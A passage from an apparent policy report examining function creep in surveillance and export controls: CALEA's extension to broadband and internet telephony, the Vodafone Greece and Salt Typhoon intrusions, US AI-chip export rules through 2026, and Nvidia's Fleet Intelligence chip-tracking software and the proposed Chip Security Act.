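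The FCC relied on a clause that lets it treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if the company provides switching or transmission, its service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, and regulating it is in the public interest. Internet telephony plainly replaced phone calls. Broadband was a harder case, but the FCC reasoned that it replaced the phone lines people had used for dial-up internet. The FCC had never used this clause before, as it acknowledged in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005).

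The exclusion for information services was still an obstacle to applying CALEA to broadband. Three years earlier, the FCC had classified cable broadband as purely an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and so freed it from much telephone regulation. The two laws define the term in almost the same words, but the FCC now decided that one service could have two parts under CALEA. The part that carried data was subject to the wiretapping duty, while email storage, web hosting and the lookup of internet addresses were not.

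A divided D.C. Circuit accepted this in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), a case brought partly on behalf of universities. The majority pointed out that CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that a company can be partly covered. It also noted that CALEA is a law-enforcement statute, whereas the 1996 Act aimed at deregulation. Judge Harry Edwards dissented on broadband, though he accepted that the FCC could cover internet telephony. He argued that nothing would be left of the exemption if the FCC could always regulate the transmission separately, because information services by definition reach customers by telecommunications. He told the FCC to ask Congress for a new law.

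Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, so the majority did not have to decide which reading was better. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, which would make the same move harder for an agency today. The FCC might still win, because CALEA expressly gives it the power to extend the law to services that replace the telephone.

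The extension comes close to function creep as Koops defines it, although it happened in public. More than 40 parties sent the FCC comments, and a court reviewed the result. Yet Deborah Tate, an FCC commissioner, insisted that "our action is not expanding the reach of the statute", as RCR Wireless reported in *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, disagreed, saying the ruling stretched a law about the telephones of 1994 to cover the internet of 2006, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. Congress did not vote on the extension, and an official compilation of the law dated December 2018 shows no amendment after 1996.

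The FBI also gained a capability it did not have to pay for, and an agency has little reason to limit its requests when others pay for them. Dempsey lists reimbursement for upgrading existing equipment and adding capacity among the essential terms of the 1994 compromise. But in 2006 the FCC ruled that carriers could not recover the cost of reconfiguring their networks, according to RCR Wireless.

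### When outsiders got in

Break-ins by outsiders are not function creep, but they still count as a cost of building the capability.

From mid-2004 until March 2005, intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and other officials. The intruders used interception functions in switches made by Ericsson, a Swedish manufacturer. According to Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, two Greek computer scientists who reconstructed the case in 2007, Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's lawful-intercept package or activated these functions, but a software upgrade in 2003 had put the underlying code on its switches anyway. The network lacked the program that staff would have used to manage authorised taps. Because Vodafone was not using the functions, its staff had little reason to watch them. The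 Greek authority for communications privacy fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006.

Salt Typhoon is a hacking campaign that came to light in 2024 and that American officials attribute to the Chinese government. The hackers reportedly targeted the communications of political figures including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then candidates, according to Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025). Jacobs reports in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* that investigators found the hackers had, over years, penetrated more than 200 phone and internet providers in the United States, including AT&T and Verizon.

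Salt Typhoon's link to wiretapping is narrower than many accounts suggest. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the intruders had copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The agencies did not say that the intruders had switched on taps themselves, as the intruders in Athens did. Salt Typhoon also broke into routers and other equipment unrelated to CALEA, so most of the damage might have happened without any wiretapping mandate.

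In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC tried to use CALEA to prevent a repeat. The law says that a tap on a carrier's switching premises may start only with lawful authority and an employee's help. The FCC ruled that this gave carriers a general duty to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. That November, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, it voted 2–1 to revoke the ruling. Carr argued that the ruling exceeded the FCC's authority, and the FCC's new leadership complained that the agency had issued it without public input. The FCC now relies on voluntary measures by carriers and narrower rules, such as security plans for submarine cables.

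These objections are reasonable, and turning a wiretapping law into a general cybersecurity law would itself have been a large change. But the result is lopsided. In 2005 the FCC read one clause of CALEA broadly, which extended the duty to make networks open to wiretaps. Twenty years later, with different members, it refused to read another clause broadly enough to require carriers to secure those networks.

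Nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether the voluntary measures are working. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had refused to release outside reviews of their security (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry*). A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns, and that one of their networks had appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). In September, senators from both parties proposed a framework of best practices and independent certification that carriers would be free to ignore (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon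 hacks*).

### Limits that held

CALEA did not become a general power to redesign communications. The encryption provision still stands, although the FBI has complained for years that it cannot access encrypted messages. Private networks, such as those that link research institutions, remain exempt except where they connect to the public internet. The encryption provision may have lasted partly because it depends on plain facts about who supplied the encryption and who can undo it, whereas the exclusion for information services depended on a definition that the FCC could interpret.

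The expansions described so far also added no new purposes or official users. CALEA requires carriers to make wiretaps possible, but the authority to wiretap comes from other laws, mainly a 1968 law for criminal investigations and a 1978 law for foreign intelligence. An agency that gained a new technical feature in 2002 still needed the appropriate court order before using it.

The federal courts also publish an annual count of criminal wiretaps, which rose from 1,154 in 1994 to a peak of 4,148 in 2015 and fell to about 2,400 by 2022. The increase is hard to attribute to CALEA. Dempsey noted in 1997 that surveillance was already at record levels, although carriers had barely begun to implement the law. The fall after 2015 is also evidence against the simple theory that people will use a capability more and more once it is available. But the count excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance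 and pen registers, the kind of order for which the FBI most wanted to expand call-identifying information.

The Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency and announced by the White House in April 1993, failed more completely. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a call. Private buyers were free to choose other products, and most did. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption that the US government could decrypt. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption. The programme had effectively ended by 1996, and Nvidia has since cited it as a warning against controls in its own chips.

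The Clipper Chip was never widely adopted, so it offers no evidence about how the government would have used it if it had been. It does show that buyers who have alternatives can stop a control before it becomes widespread. American telephone customers had no alternative under CALEA, because it applied to every carrier.

### How far the comparison carries to AI chips

A law that required location checks or operating licences in AI chips would resemble CALEA in structure. It would bind a few companies, which would put the same feature into large numbers of products, where it would mostly go unused. Legislators would also have to define which chips the law covered. Computing changes quickly, so an agency would soon have to decide whether an old definition applied to a new kind of processor or to rented computing power. Under CALEA, the FCC chose wider coverage, and its decision stood despite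 objections from the law's sponsor.

Chip controls would start with fewer legal limits than CALEA's wiretapping capabilities did. Wiretaps already required court orders when Congress passed CALEA, and the law kept that requirement. No comparable body of law governs when BIS may consult a chip's location records or which other agencies may see them. Chip controls could therefore be easier to extend to new purposes and new users, the two kinds of expansion least evident in CALEA's history.

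AI chip owners also differ from phone users. People whose phones are tapped usually cannot tell, which is partly why carriers and civil-liberties groups had to bring the cases against the FCC. The most powerful AI chips belong to relatively few companies, many of which can afford lawyers, and any of them would notice at once if its chips slowed down. They would find it harder to discover that an agency had used their location data for a new purpose.

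Many of those owners are outside the United States, which weakens the political and legal restraint but strengthens the commercial one. A data-centre company in Malaysia has no representative in Congress and would struggle to challenge an American security decision in an American court. But it can choose a different product, as buyers did with the Clipper Chip, if another supplier offers chips that are good enough.

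The largest difference is that some chip controls could stop a customer's work, whereas a wiretap leaves the call running. The intruders in Athens had to stay hidden for months to get what they wanted, but someone who stole the keys to an operating licence could do serious damage in a single day. A maker that shipped the licensing feature switched off, ready for a crisis, would have to guard it as closely as if it were in use. Unlike secret listening, the power to stop chips also lets a government make threats, and a foreign owner may give in before any chip has shut down.

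## How have export controls grown beyond their original purposes?

Export controls are a closer precedent than wiretapping in one respect, because BIS, which runs them, would probably be among the first users of chip-level controls. Since 1997, American controls have spread to more buyers, countries and activities, mostly for reasons the government stated openly. Since 2025, the government has also traded them for money and Chinese concessions.

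### From weapons programmes to Huawei

American export law has always had several purposes. During the Cold War, the government restricted exports to hold back Soviet military power, support its foreign policy and keep scarce goods at home. Function creep therefore has to be measured against the original purpose of a particular list or rule.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. BIS's predecessor first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 BIS widened the criteria to cover anyone who acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Almost any serious dispute with a foreign company fits that description, so BIS could make later additions without changing the rules again.

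Two sets of additions to the Entity List in 2019 had nothing to do with such weapons. In May BIS listed Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates, citing an American indictment that accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran. In October it listed 28 Chinese government bodies and companies, including many police bureaux, for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Human rights were a new purpose for the list, although American export law had restricted sales of police equipment on those grounds since the 1970s.

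About a week after the Huawei listing took effect, President Trump said that Huawei might be included in a trade deal with China, which raised the possibility of using the listing as leverage in trade talks. The deal that the two countries signed in January 2020 left the company on the list.

### Goods made outside the United States

Listing Huawei did not stop foreign factories from making its chips. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains two rules that extend American jurisdiction to goods made abroad. One, the de minimis rule, covers foreign products that contain enough American content, normally 25%, or 10% for countries under sanctions. The rule would therefore cover a $100,000 foreign machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts if it went to a sanctioned country, but not if it went to most others.

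The foreign direct product rule reaches further. It covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain nothing American. Huawei, for example, designed phone processors in China, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan using American machines. In May 2020 BIS ruled that anyone using such machines to make chips to Huawei's designs needed an American licence to supply those chips. TSMC could not run its factories without American equipment, so it stopped taking new orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, and its shipments ended that September.

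The same method covers AI chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, and one of them may go to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS's January 2025 version of the rule applies to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide" (reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS has since abandoned most of that regulation but kept the worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

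### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The first AI chip rules, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send the most advanced chips, and equipment for making them, to China and Macau. A chip counted as advanced only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers.

A year later BIS replaced connection speed with a measure of a chip's computing power per unit of area. The change brought Nvidia's slower versions and some weaker chips under the controls. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. The new countries included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS had seen Chinese companies using third countries to obtain restricted chips, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises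 Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

In December 2024 BIS added more than 140 names to the Entity List. It also began treating a software licence key as a new export of whatever the key unlocks. According to Mondaq, this affects hardware as well as software. If a chip needed a new operating licence every year, each renewal could count as an export that BIS might refuse.

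The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the largest expansion. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. It also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. The aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers and countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

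Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before then, the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS kept its older controls on China and warned that foreign firms might be added to the Entity List if they helped Chinese companies train AI models that could support weapons programmes or military intelligence. The rule was not formally withdrawn for another 18 months.

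### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure about an older requirement. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was elsewhere. The rule had moved part of this requirement into its own worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

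On 31 May 2026, BIS settled the matter in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The older requirement still applied, so a dealer needed a licence to sell the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. Genuine data-centre operators could keep running the chips they already had "until further notice".

That still left open whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited. Data centre operators in South-East Asia built businesses renting chips to Chinese customers.

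BIS released a rule against this business on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power.

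Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to use them for. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also requires a licence for exports to the UAE, except for deals among companies that the United States has approved in advance.

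Twelve million units is the output of about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 16,000 units per chip, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s rented 800 of them to a Chinese company, those 800 would come to 12.8 million units, putting the data centre over the limit even though the customer used only 8% of its chips. The Diffusion Rule, which industry had attacked as too broad, exempted orders of up to 26.9 million units a year for a single buyer.

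The November rule can also apply to chips that do not move. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after its chips arrive and so goes over the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" that needs its own licence. Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and BIS will presume they knew of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not tell them. Nvidia plans to use chip tracking to help enforce the export rules.

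### A wider scope or a new purpose?

Most of this growth added new targets and new powers for BIS without changing the purpose. If the aim is to deny China advanced computing power, it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying chips but let it rent the same ones in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). BIS said it issued the November rule to prevent such evasion. These are the enforcement-need slopes that Volokh described, and each step was a reasonable response to the evasion before it.

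The original purpose of the controls is in some doubt. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said the aim was to stop China from obtaining technology to modernise its military. Its press release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) again cited advanced weapons, along with AI and advanced computing. Lawyers have read the rules more broadly. Mondaq thought in 2023 that BIS's main concern was American leadership in AI, and Morrison Foerster now describes an effort to limit China's computing power for both civilian and military uses.

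The government had publicly stated an aim broader than weapons before the first chip rule. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips. BIS's wording was narrower than the government's policy from the beginning, so its shift from weapons to AI in general reflects an earlier lack of candour rather than a change of purpose.

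BIS's justification for the November rule is closer to function creep than the rule itself. According to BIS, the 2023 requirement had always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the requirement under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned rented computing.

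BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports everything in the November rule. Martin reports that even Nvidia, which says it will comply, has asked Congress to provide the authority. BIS may still win in court, but its support for the bill makes it harder to argue that it already had this power. The FCC similarly extended the wiretapping law to broadband in 2005 while denying that it was expanding anything.

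Other parts of the government also began to use the control. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Treasury runs financial sanctions, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the latest extension of the trade truce with China.

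Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department refused to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, although four other agencies wanted to. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Here the new users took over because they thought Commerce was too lenient, and the result was a stricter rule. Officials with a different mission could use the same route to write a rule for another purpose.

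BIS faces few procedural barriers to expanding export controls. The 2018 export control law exempts it from the usual requirement to seek public comment before changing a rule, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The FCC took comments before it extended the wiretapping law, whereas BIS invited comments on the remote-access rule only as the rule took effect. The Standard reports that the Commerce Department can block or allow chip exports without consulting Congress. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role.

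### Selling and trading the controls

Since 2025 the government has sought things in exchange for easing controls that have little to do with who might misuse the goods.

| Measure | What the government sought | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, August 2025 | 15% of the revenue | Trump announced it, but Nvidia reported later that month that no regulation required it |
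| Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, from December 2025 | A 25% tariff | Adopted, though Nvidia had made no sales by late February 2026 |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule, November 2025 | China's suspension of its limits on rare-earth exports | Adopted, and extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Draft licensing rules for chips, March 2026 | Investment in the United States in return for very large orders | Floated in a draft, not adopted |

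Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall below the 2023 limits. The government began requiring a licence for it anyway in April 2025, then relented in July. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids BIS to charge fees for licence applications.

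The H200 arrangement is on firmer legal ground. The H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20, and until January 2026 BIS refused licences to export it to China by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to a case-by-case review. The government also put a 25% tariff on the chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). It can collect this as an import duty because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

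The licence conditions, which BIS set out in the Federal Register, serve more than one purpose. The requirements that buyers screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access are ordinary security measures. But the exports also must not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped for use in the United States. These two conditions protect American customers from shortages, though an official could also defend them as a way to keep America's lead in AI. The 25% tariff is harder to defend on security grounds, because collecting it does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

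Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. If he is right, easing the control was good policy in itself, but that isn't a reason for the government to charge for it.

The tariff cannot have raised much so far. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, two months after Trump approved the sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In August the company said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero.

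The affiliates rule shows the change of purpose most clearly. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. A company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another is therefore covered, even if it is not listed itself.

One month later, at a summit in Busan, South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year. In return, China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the two governments extended their truce, and BIS extended the suspension to match.

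Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Nothing suggests that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) advises exporters that the rule's effect "may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy".

Rare earths matter to American weapons makers, so the government could fairly call the exchange a security decision. China had also tightened its rare-earth restrictions nine days after BIS published the affiliates rule, so the exchange partly undid an escalation that the rule may have helped to cause. But BIS had not mentioned this use when it adopted the rule. There is no evidence that officials wrote the rule as a bargaining chip, though it was soon used as one.

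The investment condition never became a general rule. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) describes a Commerce Department draft that would have required American approval for chip purchases almost anywhere in the world. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a simpler review. Buyers planning larger clusters would have needed clearance before they could apply, and might have had to disclose their business models or admit American inspectors. Press reports said the draft also tied very large orders to investment in the United States, although Capacity's account doesn't mention this. In November BIS adopted narrower licensing instead, and the law firms' summaries of that rule list no investment condition.

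At least one agreement with a chip buyer has included an investment commitment. In May 2025 the White House said that the UAE, which wanted large numbers of American chips, had committed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. A licence requirement lets officials ask each buyer for such terms, even if no regulation mentions them.

It is less clear whether the remote-access rule was also meant as leverage. It took effect on the day Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Beijing called it economic coercion. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. But a domestic scandal also explains the timing. Days before the announcement, Huang had resigned over reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive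 whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board later reinstated him. The rental loophole had also drawn complaints for years, so the rule would have made sense without a summit.

### When controls shrink

Export controls can also shrink. CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted sales to communist countries since the start of the Cold War, closed in March 1994. The enemy that had justified it was gone, and its members could not agree on a new one. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not let members veto one another's exports.

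Encryption is a more useful case because its export controls gained a new purpose and later lost it. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. At the end of that year it let companies export somewhat stronger products if they committed to developing systems that let the authorities recover the keys. The government was thus using an export control to seek the wiretapping access it had failed to get with the Clipper Chip. In January 2000 it gave up and removed most restrictions on commercial encryption. By then foreign companies were selling comparable products, and American software firms were complaining about lost sales.

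The Diffusion Rule's withdrawal was also a retreat. The worldwide licence requirement, the country limits and the control on model weights are all gone, and only part of the rule's reach returned in November. Pressure from industry and allies was again much of the reason. Foreign competition may weaken chip controls more slowly than it weakened the encryption limits, because a small foreign firm could write encryption software in the 1990s but could not make an advanced chip today.

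The H200 decision only partly fits with these cases. It shows that controls can loosen, since BIS dropped its presumption of refusal within about three years of the first chip rules. But a control can become narrower while gaining new uses. The government removed the encryption limits in 2000 without a specific payment, whereas it imposed a tariff when it loosened the H200 control and obtained rare earths in return for loosening the affiliates rule.

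The government's demands in return for relaxing a control are therefore better evidence of function creep than whether the control became tighter or looser. Customer screening serves BIS's original purpose in restricting the H200, but taking a quarter of the chip's value does not. Asking for rare earths likewise does not serve the original purpose of the affiliates rule. In such bargains, the government uses a control by relaxing it, because the other side gives something to have the restriction lifted. Both decisions support the claim that officials find new purposes for controls, though they weaken the claim that controls only expand.

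Bargaining was arguably always among the purposes of export controls, because American law lets the government restrict exports to further its foreign policy, and sanctions are supposed to end when the target behaves better. This argument holds when the relief rewards a change in the conduct that led to the restriction. It would have applied if China had stopped listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but China offered something else.

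Neither bargain fully fits Koops's definition of function creep, because the government announced both, which made the change visible. But both lacked the discussion that Koops says such a change calls for. Congress did not vote on either, and BIS issued the H200 rule and the affiliates suspension as final rules. When BIS extended the suspension, it put off considering the public comments it had already received on the affiliates rule.

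Bargaining also gives officials a reason to suspend a control instead of repealing it. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the affiliates rule. If BIS had repealed it, the United States would have to write a new rule before it could offer to suspend one again. The suspended restrictions will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts to stop them.

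## What has happened to Nvidia's chip tracking since 2025?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of function creep in chip-level controls. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres keep their chips working well. Less than a year later, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it to verify their chips for BIS audits. No law required this, though Congress is close to passing one that would require AI chip exporters to use tracking or some other check against smuggling.

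### What Nvidia promised in 2025

In the summer of 2025, some American policymakers wanted AI chips to have a kill switch, a way to disable them remotely, and others suspected that Nvidia's chips already had one. Nvidia rejected the idea in its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Export Compliance Daily covered on 7 August in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that a kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack, and said that its GPUs also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

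Some supporters of kill switches had cited phone features such as remote wipe as a model. Nvidia replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and said it had always supported software for monitoring and repairing its products with the user's knowledge and consent. By this standard, a tracking tool is acceptable if it is software and the customer can refuse it.

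The service Nvidia announced that December met both conditions. Customers would choose whether to install it, and Nvidia promoted it as a way to save power, find overheating chips and spot failing parts. The announcement did not mention smuggling or export rules.

Press reports that month described a second purpose for the software. TRT World, citing people familiar with the technology, reported that Nvidia had built a location check that could help prevent smuggling and had demonstrated it privately. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether such features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. According to a later report by the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in,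 but did not say whether it would be used against smuggling.

### What the software collects

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent records the chips' usage, power draw, temperature, errors, and driver and firmware versions. It also collects data on the server and on the connections between chips.

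The agent sends this information to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and customers see the results on a dashboard, for their whole fleet or for one site. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault records from all the chips in the service and plans to use them to predict failures.

The agent also collects each GPU's signed attestation report and sends it to a separate Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or whenever the customer asks.

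Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An auditor has weaker evidence about Hopper chips because a customer hiding a missing H100 would have to falsify the agent's reports but would not have to forge the chip's signature.

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data without changing the server's setup. In December it had said the software also could not modify the GPUs' configuration or operation. If that is right, neither Nvidia nor the US government can use Fleet Intelligence to slow or stop a chip.

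Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what the program reads and what it sends. The code does not show what happens to the data on Nvidia's servers or who else sees it. Nvidia could also add commands to a later version, though a customer who inspected the new code would probably notice.

### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as Martin reported. These companies will use it to prove which chips they have and where the chips are. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS audits will use their records. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and it has created the post of chief compliance officer.

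The announcement was an abrupt change of position. When MIT Technology Review asked in early October whether the tool could help against smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and called the known diversion of American chips insignificant, Infobae reports. By the end of November, American officials were investigating the Nvidia customer Megaspeed, BIS had issued its remote-access rules, and Huang was due to testify to Congress the next day.

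The new purpose also made it hard to keep the service optional, because a smuggler would never volunteer to install tracking software. While the service was optional, a chip that sent no reports might belong to an honest customer who had not signed up. Once every neocloud must report, a missing chip stands out, though the lack of reports does not show where it has gone.

The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the companies covered as "some overseas cloud providers" that specialise in AI. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number for a company that runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service.

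Companies outside the requirement may adopt the tool anyway. American exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, where the Illinois supplier International Computer Concepts has a hub. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the company, told Martin that it would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. BIS could therefore make the tool close to compulsory for a whole region by treating such promises favourably, without writing a rule.

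### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would give chip tracking a legal basis, although its requirements have loosened since 2025. Senator Cotton's version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill a week later. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted at the end of August still required every covered chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification".

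Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, proposed a more flexible text in June 2026. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". The department could accept any of these methods:

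- regular audits or stock checks at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another body the department trusts;
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

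An exporter could therefore comply without putting any tracking in the chip, if the department allowed it. But Infobae reports that location checks are the hardest option to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that they were also the cheapest. Fleet Intelligence seems well suited to this method, since it is software and already estimates location from signal delays.

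Nvidia had earlier been less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement two weeks later made his account more believable.

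### Disablement and later uses of the data

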